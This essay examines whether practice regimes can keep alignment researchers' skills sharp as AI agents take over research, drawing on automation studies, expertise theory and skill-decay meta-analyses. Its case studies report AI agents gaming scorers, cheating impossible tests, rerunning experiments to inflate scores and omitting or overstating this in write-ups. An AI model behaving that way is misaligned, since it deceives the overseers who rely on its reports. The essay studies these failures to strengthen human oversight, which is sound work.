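# Practice regimes that keep alignment researchers doing hands-on research

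## What are practice regimes for alignment researchers, and what problem are they meant to solve?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to check that they do. AI agents, which are AI models that can operate a computer and carry out long tasks, now do a growing share of this research by proposing methods, running experiments and writing up results. This is called automated alignment research, and people still judge its results. A practice regime is a standing arrangement that makes those people deliberately use a skill, whether or not their daily work requires it. Airlines have long had a version of this called recurrent training, in which qualified operators must repeat training and tests at fixed intervals to keep their licence or post. Most practice regimes for alignment researchers are still proposals.

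### A working week in alignment research

Suppose a small team wants to know whether a model that has learned to please its users will also hide mistakes in its own work. The team first has to turn this into a question that an experiment can answer, and decide to spend the next month on it rather than on one of a dozen other ideas. The team may then train a model organism, an AI model deliberately given a flaw so that researchers can study it, and write several hundred test situations and code to score the model's answers.

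Researchers spend much of the week debugging. Some failures are obvious, such as a training run that crashes overnight. Others are easy to miss. The run finishes, the graph looks good, and only someone who reads fifty of the answers notices that the scoring code rewards long ones. At the end, the team has to decide whether the effect is real, an accident of this model and dataset, or explained just as well by something less interesting.

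OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company's researchers use AI agents, divides research work into six phases taken from the research group Epoch AI: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. All six involve two skills. Production skill is the ability to do research oneself, which includes choosing a question, designing and running an experiment, and finding out why it failed. Evaluation skill is the ability to tell whether research by someone else, or by an AI, is sound. The person who reads fifty answers and spots the faulty scoring uses both.

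Alignment work depends heavily on evaluation skill because there are often no known correct answers to check results against. Transformer's news feature *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* says that the behaviours researchers most need to detect, such as deception, are also the hardest to spot. Some of the work consists of hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear success criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Deciding whether the evidence for a new model's safety is good enough may well be one of these tasks.

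### How much of the work AI now does

The experiment behind Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), published in April, gave nine copies of the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 an alignment problem to solve. The problem was weak-to-strong supervision: getting good performance out of a strong model when only a weaker model is available to teach it. The weak teacher stands in for people, and the strong pupil for future systems more capable than the people overseeing them. Progress on it has a simple score, the "performance gap recovered":

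score = (pupil's performance − teacher's performance) ÷ (pupil's best possible performance − teacher's performance)

A pupil scores 0 if it ends up no better than its teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would have by learning from correct answers.

Two human researchers first spent seven days refining four of the most promising methods from earlier work, and reached a score of 0.23. The agents then had five more days. Each had a workspace, a forum for sharing findings with the others, and a server that scored any method the agent tried. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting hint and let it decide how to proceed. After 800 combined hours, the agents reached 0.97. Their work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

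The human baseline came from only 112 hours of work, by two people working eight hours a day for a week, which was about a seventh of the agents' total. The agents' best method also generalized unevenly, scoring 0.94 on mathematics tasks that the agents had not seen and 0.47 on coding tasks. When the researchers applied it to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it brought no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic had chosen the problem because it has a single objective measure of success, which most alignment problems lack.

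In this study, people still chose the problem, built the scoring and inspected the entries. On mathematics tasks, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it told the strong model to pick that answer and bypassed the teacher. On a coding task, an agent ran the code it was supposed to assess and read off the result. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries, which required recognizing that the high scores did not come from the intended method. Anthropic concluded that the bottleneck in alignment research could shift from generating ideas to evaluating them.

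The laboratories' own figures are broader and cover AI research and development as a whole. The most quoted one comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), which the company plans to update regularly, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). It reports that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's research and development work as of August. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, puts the share at under 1% in February and notes that Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously. To get the figure, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude investigated how staff and agents had carried them out, and a separate Claude model assigned the grades, so the 26% is an AI model's estimate of its own contribution.

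Here, AI "leads" when it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects the course and approves the output. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that a person can do all of that without understanding the work. They also cite Anthropic's figure of above 90% for the looser category of work in which AI at least "collaborates".

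OpenAI instead compares how much time agents and people spend working. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour, whereas before June the agents' total had been smaller than the humans'. The same data suggest that people were still involved, since high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote, and over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI says people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

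Outsiders can only partly check such numbers. When the nonprofit evaluator METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The headline figures also don't separate alignment from other research, so the share of alignment work that AI now leads could be higher or lower than 26%.

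### From doing to approving

The case for practice regimes rests on the worry that as people move from doing research to approving it, the skills they no longer use will fade. Their approval would then be a less reliable sign that the work is sound.

The first step is well under way, at least for code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and predicts that people will stop writing code and only review it once AI-written code is as good as theirs. One employee had not written any code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Bodkin and colleagues quote two OpenAI researchers who describe a similar change. Daniel Selsam wrote in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026) that researchers are losing "the ability and the will to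 take true ownership" of research that models drive, and that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". The other, who posts under the pseudonym roon, says staff have little choice but to ask one copy of the Astra model to read what another has produced, though people were still reading the code about one model generation earlier.

These few remarks come from people who chose to speak, so they don't show how common the experience is. They are consistent with reports of limited human review at Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes human code review as already the bottleneck inside the company. IT之家 reported that Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week for a closer look, and that about 50 of those reach a human reviewer.

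The second step concerns skill decay, the loss of a learned skill over a period without use. How much people lose depends partly on the retention interval, the time between the last use of a skill and the next test of it. Deskilling is the loss of a skill because a machine now does the work, while never-skilling is the failure to acquire it because a machine did the work from the start. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is about industrial process control, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people to monitor the machine and take over when it fails, yet removes the daily practice that would keep them able to do either.

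For alignment researchers, this step is an inference, because nobody has published measurements of their skills before and after agents arrived. The evidence comes from other professions and from trials such as Shen and Tamkin's (2026), which studied software developers learning a new programming library. Anthropic raised the question of how to maintain technical expertise in an earlier study of its own engineers, when Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 were its most capable models.

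To illustrate the third step, suppose that one AI-produced result in ten has a serious flaw, and that a reviewer approves 95% of the sound results and 20% of the flawed ones. About 2% of the approved results are then flawed. If the reviewer's skill fades until 80% of the flawed results get through, the flawed share of approved results rises to nearly 9%, close to the 10% expected with no review. The overall approval rate rises only from 87.5% to 93.5%, which a manager could easily read as a sign that the agents are improving. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that people overseeing AI can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise when they should, and that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control.

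*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation can increase the need for oversight, because agents produce more experiments, code and decisions for people to check, and faster progress raises the stakes of each decision. It can also reduce the oversight that research gets, because companies may employ fewer researchers, AI results may become harder to follow, and researchers who do less hands-on work may lose the detailed knowledge of systems and code that they need to spot errors.

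Chan and colleagues also give reasons the gap could shrink. Agents free up human time that could go into oversight, they leave extensive logs, they may come to make fewer errors than people, and they can help build better tools for checking. The paper does not estimate whether the gap will grow or shrink overall. Practice regimes affect one factor in the gap, the expertise that forms part of what the paper calls oversight capacity. Capacity does not guarantee oversight, since a company with highly skilled reviewers can still decide to skip the review. Practice also takes hours that the same people could spend reviewing.

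### Four regimes and three aims

Proposals for keeping researchers in practice fall into four groups. The examples here are illustrations of how each might look in a laboratory.

Reserving problems means setting some research aside for people. A team might work on a question like weak-to-strong supervision for two weeks with its coding agents switched off, before anyone looks at what the agents have found. This work is unaided, meaning that AI doesn't help with the parts the practice is meant to exercise, though the team could still use it to book computing time or tidy up a graph.

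A second approach is to have researchers reproduce a fixed share of AI results. For example, a researcher might take one result in twenty, rebuild the experiment from its written description without the agents' code, and compare the numbers. Bodkin and colleagues propose a similar practice called a comprehension audit, an oral examination in which the people responsible for AI-assisted research explain it to independent auditors.

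Rotation moves people between jobs rather than changing their tasks within one job. Someone who has spent nine months reviewing agents' output might spend the next three designing, running and debugging their own experiments, then return to reviewing.

The last group consists of simulated exercises, like a pilot's training in a flight simulator. In an auditing game, one team plants a flaw in a model and other teams, who do not know what it is, try to find it. A laboratory could run one every quarter. It could also slip a fake result into the ordinary review queue, such as a high score that a method got by bypassing the teacher, and see who notices.

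Advocates of practice regimes can have different aims. One is to maintain the skills of people who learned to do research before agents did most of it. Another is to train newcomers, who will need more hours, easier problems and somebody to explain what went wrong. Some of that teaching used to happen in the course of ordinary work. OpenAI says that several teams that held office hours to help researchers troubleshoot experiments saw attendance decline in 2026, and that one stopped holding them. Agents now solve many of those problems faster, but a newcomer who takes a broken experiment to an agent may miss the chance to watch an experienced colleague find the fault.

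The third aim is to catch errors in the research along the way, and it can conflict with the other two. A lab that wants to catch errors should reproduce the most heavily relied-on results, or those that look suspicious. To train newcomers, it would do better to pick problems with known answers, and to maintain old skills, it would pick whatever its senior people have gone longest without doing. Each aim also needs a different test of success. A year of reproductions that finds no errors may still have kept the researchers in practice. If they let an agent do the rebuilding, the year may have confirmed many results without giving any of them practice.

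## Must people be able to do alignment research in order to judge it?

Practice regimes for reviewers make sense only if people who lose skill at doing research also get worse at judging it, and if that decline takes them below the level that oversight requires. A reviewer who has become somewhat worse at spotting flaws may still be good enough if the flaws that matter are obvious. The required level could also be so high that no amount of practice would bring anyone up to it.

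The strong form of the claim is that only people who can currently do a kind of research can judge it. A lab would then have to keep every reviewer in practice in every method they review. The weak form is that past research experience makes people better judges to some degree. If so, the lab would want to know how large the benefit is before committing resources to it. The developmental form is that people can acquire judgement only by producing research, though they may keep it after they stop. Newcomers would then need years of hands-on work, but their senior colleagues could leave the experiments to agents.

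### When checking is easier than doing

As a general rule, the strong form is false, because people can check many answers that they could not have found. Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, a paper about AI and university mathematics teaching, uses the example of an eigenvector, a vector that a matrix stretches or shrinks without turning it off its line. To check a proposed eigenvector v, a student multiplies it by the matrix A and sees whether the result is some number λ times v:

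Av = λv

If A has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), multiplying A by the vector (1, 1) gives (3, 3), so (1, 1) is an eigenvector with λ = 3. The student can confirm this with only multiplication and addition, without knowing how anyone found the vector.

Osano calls a check like this bounded, meaning that it takes little effort and does not require the checker to redo the work. Alignment research has bounded checks too. A computer program can confirm that each step of a formal proof follows from the ones before, although a person still has to decide whether the theorem matters for safety. In Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment, people could see that 0.97 was better than 0.23 without being able to invent the agents' methods themselves.

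People can also judge research by how it was produced. In his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith distinguishes output-focused evaluation, which examines the work itself, from process-focused evaluation, which examines whoever or whatever produced it. Someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can try to follow the physics, or look into the peer review and the reputations of the professors who wrote it. Most real evaluation mixes the two, and managers who no longer do research rely heavily on process-focused evaluation.

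That option is weaker when the researcher is an AI. Carlsmith points out that people often have good evidence that a human colleague is trying to do good work, and that such evidence may be harder to get about an AI. Reviewers then have to rely more on judging the output itself, where a lack of research skill would do the most damage.

### Expertise without practice

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans argue that people can come to understand a field through long conversation with those who practise it. They call this understanding interactional expertise, and a practitioner's own ability contributory expertise. A review of their book *Rethinking Expertise* in American Scientist (2008) explains contributory expertise as having enough skill and tacit knowledge (know-how that people cannot fully put into words) to take a full part in an activity, such as running experiments in a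 specialised science. *Experiments with interactional expertise* (Collins, Evans and colleagues, 2006) describes interactional expertise as the medium of communication in peer review and review committees, which makes it directly relevant to people who approve research.

Collins was thinking partly of himself. He had spent decades among gravitational-wave physicists. He could not do their calculations, contribute to their papers or help build their apparatus, but he believed he understood the field well enough to make reasonable technical judgements.

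He and his colleagues tested the idea with an imitation game, in which a judge puts open-ended questions to a practitioner and to someone who has only interactional expertise, then tries to tell which is which. In *An Imitation Game concerning gravitational wave physics* (2016), Collins tried to pass as one of the physicists. In the best-known experiment, judges could not distinguish colour-blind people from people who see colour, according to the researchers' account quoted in Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008). The researchers attributed this to colour-blind people spending their whole lives immersed in the language of people who see colour.

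This is good evidence that people can learn to talk like practitioners without practising, but weaker evidence that they can review like practitioners. A colour-blind person who passes the test still cannot say whether two paint samples match, and reviewing research is often more like judging that match than like talking about colour. *Clarifying interactional and contributory expertise* (2014) considers the distinction between the two kinds of expertise fruitful, but finds substantial inconsistencies and unnecessary vagueness in how Collins and Evans use it.

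Interactional expertise also depends on other people's practice. American Scientist's reviewer calls it "parasitical", and Collins could acquire his only because he could talk to physicists who were doing experiments. An alignment team could probably include some excellent reviewers who never run an experiment, but if nobody on the team ran experiments, it is unclear whom the next reviewers would learn from. They might learn by talking with AI agents instead, but the colour-blindness result does not show that this would work, because those participants learned from people with direct experience of colour.

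### What hands-on work teaches

Suppose an agent reports that a new training method cut a model's rate of deceptive answers from 40% to 5%. A reviewer can confirm the arithmetic and rerun the scoring code. Someone who has trained such models might also suspect that the model now declines most of the questions, or that its answers have become too vague for the scorer to mark as false. A checklist could include both problems, but only after someone had run into them and written them down. The main argument for hands-on practice is that researchers learn to spot such problems by running into them in their own experiments.

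Osano gives a more general version of this argument. Some checks are unbounded, because there is nothing to substitute the answer into. One example is deciding whether an exponential or a logistic curve is the right model of a growing population. Early on, the two curves can fit the data almost equally well, so choosing between them requires judging whether something will eventually limit the growth, which the modeller also had to judge. Osano argues that such checks take essentially the same competence as doing the work, and often more, since a plausible error is harder to catch than to avoid.

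The evidence Osano cites comes from students. Selden and Selden (2003) asked undergraduates to decide whether purported proofs proved a theorem. Their accuracy could be poor, and they sometimes relied on format, symbols or apparent authority instead of the logic. Studies of reading comprehension have also found that people's confidence in their understanding of technical material correlates only weakly with how well they understand it. If the same is true of researchers, those who have become worse at evaluating research may not notice. But these studies do not separate the effects of practice and knowledge. Undergraduates have done less mathematics than professors and also know less of it, so their mistakes cannot show whether a well-read person who never writes proofs would do better.

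For the developmental form, Osano draws on a tradition in which students build a mathematical concept by carrying out the procedure behind it, for example coming to understand limits by computing them. Researchers disagree about how much unaided struggle this takes. According to cognitive load theory, which is about the limits of working memory, novices learn best from guided instruction and worked examples. But research on "productive failure" has found that students can learn more deeply if they first try a problem and fail, provided that instruction follows. Both sides agree that learners have to do some of the thinking themselves, even if that only means explaining each step of a worked example.

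If explaining somebody else's solution can build understanding, newcomers might acquire some of their judgement by working carefully through an agent's experiments. That would weaken the strictest developmental claim, that people must construct solutions themselves before they delegate. Osano leaves open whether they must, or whether the claim only reflects how universities have taught mathematics so far.

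One counterexample is the calculator, which on balance did not destroy mathematical competence as teachers once feared. Osano replies that a calculator cannot formulate a model or construct a proof, so students still had to practise everything above arithmetic. A calculator is also reliable at what it does. Generative AI produces plausible work at every level, from arithmetic to research arguments, and a novice can't easily tell when that work is wrong.

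AI could also help people with unbounded checks, for instance by breaking a hard judgement into smaller ones or by having two AIs argue opposite sides. Carlsmith doubts that this removes the need for expertise. In his example, a huge team of average online gig workers would still be badly placed to evaluate new string theory research, even with the task divided up and AIs debating the relevant points. This is an intuition about an extreme case, so it is weak evidence about an experienced alignment researcher who has not run an experiment for a year.

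### Which kind of checking alignment needs

How much this matters for alignment depends on how many of its checks are bounded. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) sorts research tasks from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as writing the code for an experiment, have clear success criteria, and experts reliably agree on the answers. On fuzzy tasks, reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. Nearly anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't define one. The difficulty comes from fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, which people tend to misjudge.

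Two of these tasks are central to the paper's argument. One is deciding what a measurement means. A company can train a model to do better on a mathematics benchmark and check the score, but it cannot safely deploy a possibly dangerous model to see whether it causes a disaster. Researchers therefore use proxies, such as honesty tests or experiments on model organisms, and someone has to judge how much these reveal about the model they are worried about.

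The other task is combining many results into one safety assessment. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten AI-written papers, each providing evidence that the next model is not scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. To put illustrative numbers on this, suppose that the reader starts out at 50%, and that each paper's result is twice as likely if the model is safe as if it is scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds in favour of safety become

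2 × 2 × … × 2 (ten times) = 1,024 to 1

and the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten share one untested assumption and stand or fall together, they count as a single piece of evidence. The odds are then only 2 to 1, and the probability of scheming is 33%. A reviewer could reproduce each of the ten experiments perfectly and still arrive at the wrong number.

Carlsmith is more optimistic about much of the field, and he divides research by how people evaluate it. They judge some work only by whether a number goes up. In what he calls normal science, which includes biology and physics, people ask whether an experiment was well designed and whether the hypothesis fits the data, and their record of answering these questions is fairly strong. He puts most empirical alignment research in this group, including experiments on model organisms. In conceptual research, such as philosophy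 or forecasting the distant future, people evaluate arguments mainly by thinking about them, and their record is much weaker. Some alignment research is conceptual, including work on threat models and overall safety strategies.

Carlsmith counts model organisms as fairly easy to evaluate, while Bowkis and colleagues use them to illustrate hard judgements. Much of this apparent disagreement disappears if we separate the experiment from its implications. Whether a training method removed a planted flaw from a small model is a question for normal science, but it is largely a conceptual question whether the result is evidence about a much more capable model, whose flaws nobody planted. Carlsmith himself says that a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, is at least partly a conceptual project.

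Hands-on practice should therefore help most in the middle of this range. Reviewers need little research skill to read a benchmark score they have good reason to trust, but they plausibly need a good deal to judge whether an experiment supports its conclusion. Practice ought in principle to help with purely conceptual work too, because judging it is much the same activity as producing it, but philosophers practise constantly and still disagree.

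### Errors that get past skilled reviewers

Human research contains mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect mistakes in research by AI agents to be harder to find, even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone.

Optimisation pressure may be the most important of these. Developers train agents partly on human approval, which removes the errors people notice and leaves the ones they don't. Suppose that a hundred papers contain ten statistical errors and ten badly chosen proxies, and that reviewers catch 90% of the statistical errors and 30% of the bad proxies. They find 12 of the 20 errors, or 60%. If training then reduces each kind of error by the proportion they caught, the next hundred papers will contain one statistical error and seven bad proxies. Reviewers with the same skill will catch about three of those eight, or 38%. Five errors will get through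 instead of eight, but if the agents also produce ten times as many papers, about 50 will.

Other mistakes may not resemble human ones. An agent testing a model might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test to the model. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so reviewers might not think to look for it. Experience of human research could even mislead reviewers by teaching them to look in the wrong places, though debugging agents' experiments could teach them what agents get wrong. Agents trained on the same data in the same way may also repeat each other's errors, which makes agreement among them less reassuring. Eventually, solutions may rest on arguments that no person can follow.

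Many errors are still relatively easy to catch. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on coding tasks that were impossible to solve honestly. They worry about what will happen as agents take on work that is harder to verify.

This reasoning also counts against practice regimes. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium that light waves supposedly needed to travel through, even though they did plenty of physics. Later experiments and theories corrected them. Alignment researchers may not be corrected in time, because an overly optimistic assessment could lead a company to deploy a misaligned model before anyone finds the error. Bowkis and colleagues therefore think that selecting and training human judges more carefully is unlikely to be enough, since "human judgement is fundamentally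 limited".

Training judges can still be useful. The remedies the paper discusses are to train agents on easier tasks and rely on the skill carrying over, or to split hard judgements into smaller parts that people can check. With the second approach, people must still judge, for example, how relevant an experiment on a particular model organism is to a new model. Someone who has built model organisms may well judge this better than someone who has only read about them, but the paper does not measure the difference.

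*AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists "expertise-limited verification" as just one of five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI. The others are biased judgement, contested values, limited attention and throughput, and limited counterfactual reasoning. Besides building expertise, running experiments might improve a reviewer's counterfactual reasoning, but it will not give them more time or settle whose values an AI should follow.

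### Where human ideas added nothing

The best recent evidence that alignment work can go well without human production skill comes from Anthropic. In a study published in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had agents try to fix ten kinds of misbehaviour in small AI models:

- sycophancy, deception, hallucination and concealing uncertainty
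- giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards
- prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing
- power seeking, reward hacking, social bias and privacy violations

For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a shared literature survey, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. After an AI monitor approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored the model on three to five public benchmarks. As in the weak-to-strong experiment, the score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved.

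The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any of them is zero. A method that achieved 90% of the possible improvement on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 60%. The evaluator also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

The best methods achieved from 26% of the possible improvement (for sycophancy) to 96% (for reward hacking). For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and for nearly every failure they also appeared in open-ended conversations with an AI auditor. In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model closed 65% of the safety gap on these ten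 failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

For comparison, 28 researchers contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. They averaged two and a half years' experience in AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the team then implemented and scored the same way. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, every human idea either failed to score above zero or impaired the model's general abilities.

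The study also tested whether people could help by setting the direction. In 30 new runs, the agents began with one of the human ideas, implemented it faithfully and then improved on it or abandoned it. In another 30, the agents chose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well, and giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either.

These comparisons have important limits, most of which Chen and colleagues point out. The researchers submitted an idea once and could not revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so benefited from luck. Stronger researchers with more time might have done better. Both groups of agents had read the same human-written literature, so the experiment tested only whether one further human idea helped. The most important limit is that public benchmarks defined success. Chen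 and colleagues give this as a reason the work was comparatively safe to automate, since a benchmark rather than a fallible human decided whether a fix worked.

The findings therefore apply mainly to producing research. They suggest that on well-measured problems, a reviewer's ability to invent a better training method is worth little. People still had to choose and validate the benchmarks, and those choices mattered because when the agents optimised a single benchmark, their methods did not generalise. An AI monitor also caught 39 cases of cheating among 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method so that random variation might raise its score. Before the monitor could be used, someone had to recognise that the scores alone would not be enough.

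### Where the reviewers had to know the work

Results look different when the question is open-ended. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) obtained the research questions behind two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. One question was how the personas of language models are structured and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resemble the data it was designed for. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each question, plus computing time for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the paper it wrote on each.

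They gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had handled all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their initial hypotheses resembled the authors' own. But they dropped promising ideas after small tests and drew conclusions their evidence did not support. One agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. The reviewer called this "a huge leap". A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures.

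The choice of judges matters here as much as the scores. Kirgis and colleagues did not want to rely on ordinary peer review, partly because it is inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. Those reviewers were researchers, though often not experts in the paper's topic, so general research experience evidently does not guarantee reliable judgement. The original authors had spent months on the questions the agents were trying to answer, which suggests that practice may need to be close to the work under review to help much.

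It only suggests this, because nobody without that experience reviewed the same two papers under the same conditions. The authors also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the problem.

In fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own AI reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. Kirgis and colleagues see this as a sign that AI may be better at judging research than at producing it, which would be another counterexample to the strong form. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. The human experts were better mainly at recognizing which problems were fatal. The AI reviews listed the fatal problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as similarly important and responded by adding caveats.

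Even a numerical score can require this kind of judgement. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that they had never seen. The task came from general AI research, not alignment. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time. On a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But it made training slower, and the figure dropped to 15% when Epoch AI compared the methods after similar amounts of time. Claude Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement.

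Both write-ups made the results look better than they were. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a higher score, and their own reasoning showed that they knew this was misleading. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol left them out. Both models also overstated how original their methods were. People therefore had to check every result, which required knowing how much scores vary between identical runs, which earlier methods the supposedly new ones resembled, and that a slower technique needs a fairer comparison.

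People can learn all of that from books and colleagues, and much of the checking then becomes routine. An automated monitor could flag repeated runs, as Anthropic's did. Epoch AI's experience therefore supports the weak form better than the strong one. It shows that reviewers need detailed knowledge of how experiments can mislead, but not that they must run experiments themselves to keep that knowledge.

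### How to test the claim directly

An experiment could distinguish between these possibilities. Bowkis and colleagues suggest studying oversight with research problems solved too recently for the models to know the answers, and with tasks that experts can judge and non-experts cannot. A laboratory could adapt this by giving agent-written papers, some sound and some with known flaws, to researchers who run experiments every week, researchers who stopped a year ago, and well-read colleagues who have only reviewed research.

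If the first two groups did equally well and both beat the third, the result would favour the developmental form, and the lab should spend its practice hours on newcomers. If those who had stopped did worse than those still running experiments, experienced staff would need practice too. If all three groups missed the same flaws, more practice of the usual kind would probably not help. Since people who keep doing experiments may differ from those who give them up, a better version would randomly assign reviewers to several months of either hands-on work or reviewing, and test both groups before and after.

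## How fast do complex cognitive skills fade without use?

A laboratory that wants its reviewers to keep their hands-on skills has to decide how often they should practise. An occasional refresher will be enough if a researcher can go two years without debugging an experiment and still do it well, but if the skill fades within weeks, they would have to practise almost every month. Psychologists have studied skill decay for more than a century, but mostly with tasks far narrower than research, such as tracking a moving target or giving CPR.

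### Train, wait and test again

Most studies of skill decay follow the same plan, according to *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998). Researchers train a group to a criterion, such as one attempt without errors, and test it. The group then stops using the skill for a set period, called the retention interval, and takes the test again.

One study may count errors and another seconds, so reviewers who want to combine them divide each loss by the standard deviation, which measures how much people's scores differ from one another:

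d = (average score after the break − average score just after training) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose that trainees average 80 points out of 100, with a standard deviation of 10, and that a year later they average 66. The loss is 14 points, or 1.4 standard deviations, so d = −1.4. If the original scores followed a bell curve, the average trainee has dropped from the middle of the newly trained group to about its 8th percentile.

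People in this example kept more than four-fifths of their score, so the 92% is not the share of their skill that they lost. If the standard deviation had been 4 instead of 10, the same d would have meant a fall from 80 points to about 74. Even Arthur and colleagues write that after a year the average participant was performing at "less than 92% of their performance level", when 92% looks like the share of newly trained people who would do better. A lab also can't tell from an effect size alone whether someone is still good enough, because that depends on the pass mark.

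### How much people lose over time

Arthur and colleagues gathered 189 data points from 53 articles and dropped 11 outliers. The table gives their results for the remaining 178. The last column shows the bell-curve conversion for each row.

| Time without use | Data points | Average d | Average person's percentile among the newly trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 3 | 0.02 | 51st |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | −1.01 | 16th |
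| 8 to 14 days | 13 | −1.52 | 6th |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | −0.93 | 18th |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | −0.65 | 26th |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | −1.39 | 8th |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | −1.03 | 15th |
| More than 365 days | 3 | −1.27 | 10th |

Each row contains different people who had learned different tasks, so the differences between rows partly reflect the tasks. People tested after one to three months had lost less than people tested within a week, so the rows don't form a forgetting curve. About half of the data come from breaks of a week or less. The figure for breaks of over a year comes from only three data points, and the paper's text gives it as −1.4 instead of −1.27.

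*Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* (Wang, 2010; published with colleagues in 2013), a later meta-analysis, found smaller losses. It combined 111 effects from 35 manuscripts on training relevant to workplaces. The average loss was 0.38 standard deviations, which would put the average person at about the 35th percentile of the newly trained. Losses were 0.08 standard deviations within a day and ranged from 0.24 to 0.84 for longer breaks, with no clear linear relationship between break length and loss. No break exceeded 180 days. Only eight articles appear in both meta-analyses, so the two analyses mostly summarize different studies.

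The largest data set covers only skills that involve movement, such as inserting a breathing tube or putting a golf ball. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) drew on 457 sources, selected from more than 20,000 abstracts, and treated time as a continuous variable instead of sorting it into bands. Accuracy fell by about 0.08 standard deviations a month, and speed by about 0.06. Training had raised accuracy by 1.49 standard deviations on average, and the model predicts a loss of 1.18 after a year, which leaves about a fifth of the gain. According to the journal version, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), people lose half of their accuracy gain after about six and a half months without use, and half of their speed gain after about 13.

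These monthly rates are less precise than they look, because only 14 of the 493 retention intervals behind them were longer than a year. The true losses may also be larger. In 122 cases, people did better after a break of more than a week than at the end of training, which Tatel thinks is partly because they were relearning the skill during the test. Some may also have practised without the researchers knowing.

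Tatel also reran the older analysis using only movement skills from studies published by 1998. The average loss of accuracy in the first week was then 0.13 standard deviations instead of 1.01. One likely reason is that the original data set included tasks such as memorising nonsense syllables, which people forget quickly. Both numbers are hard to apply to research, which involves little movement and is nothing like those memory tasks.

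### Which skills fade fastest

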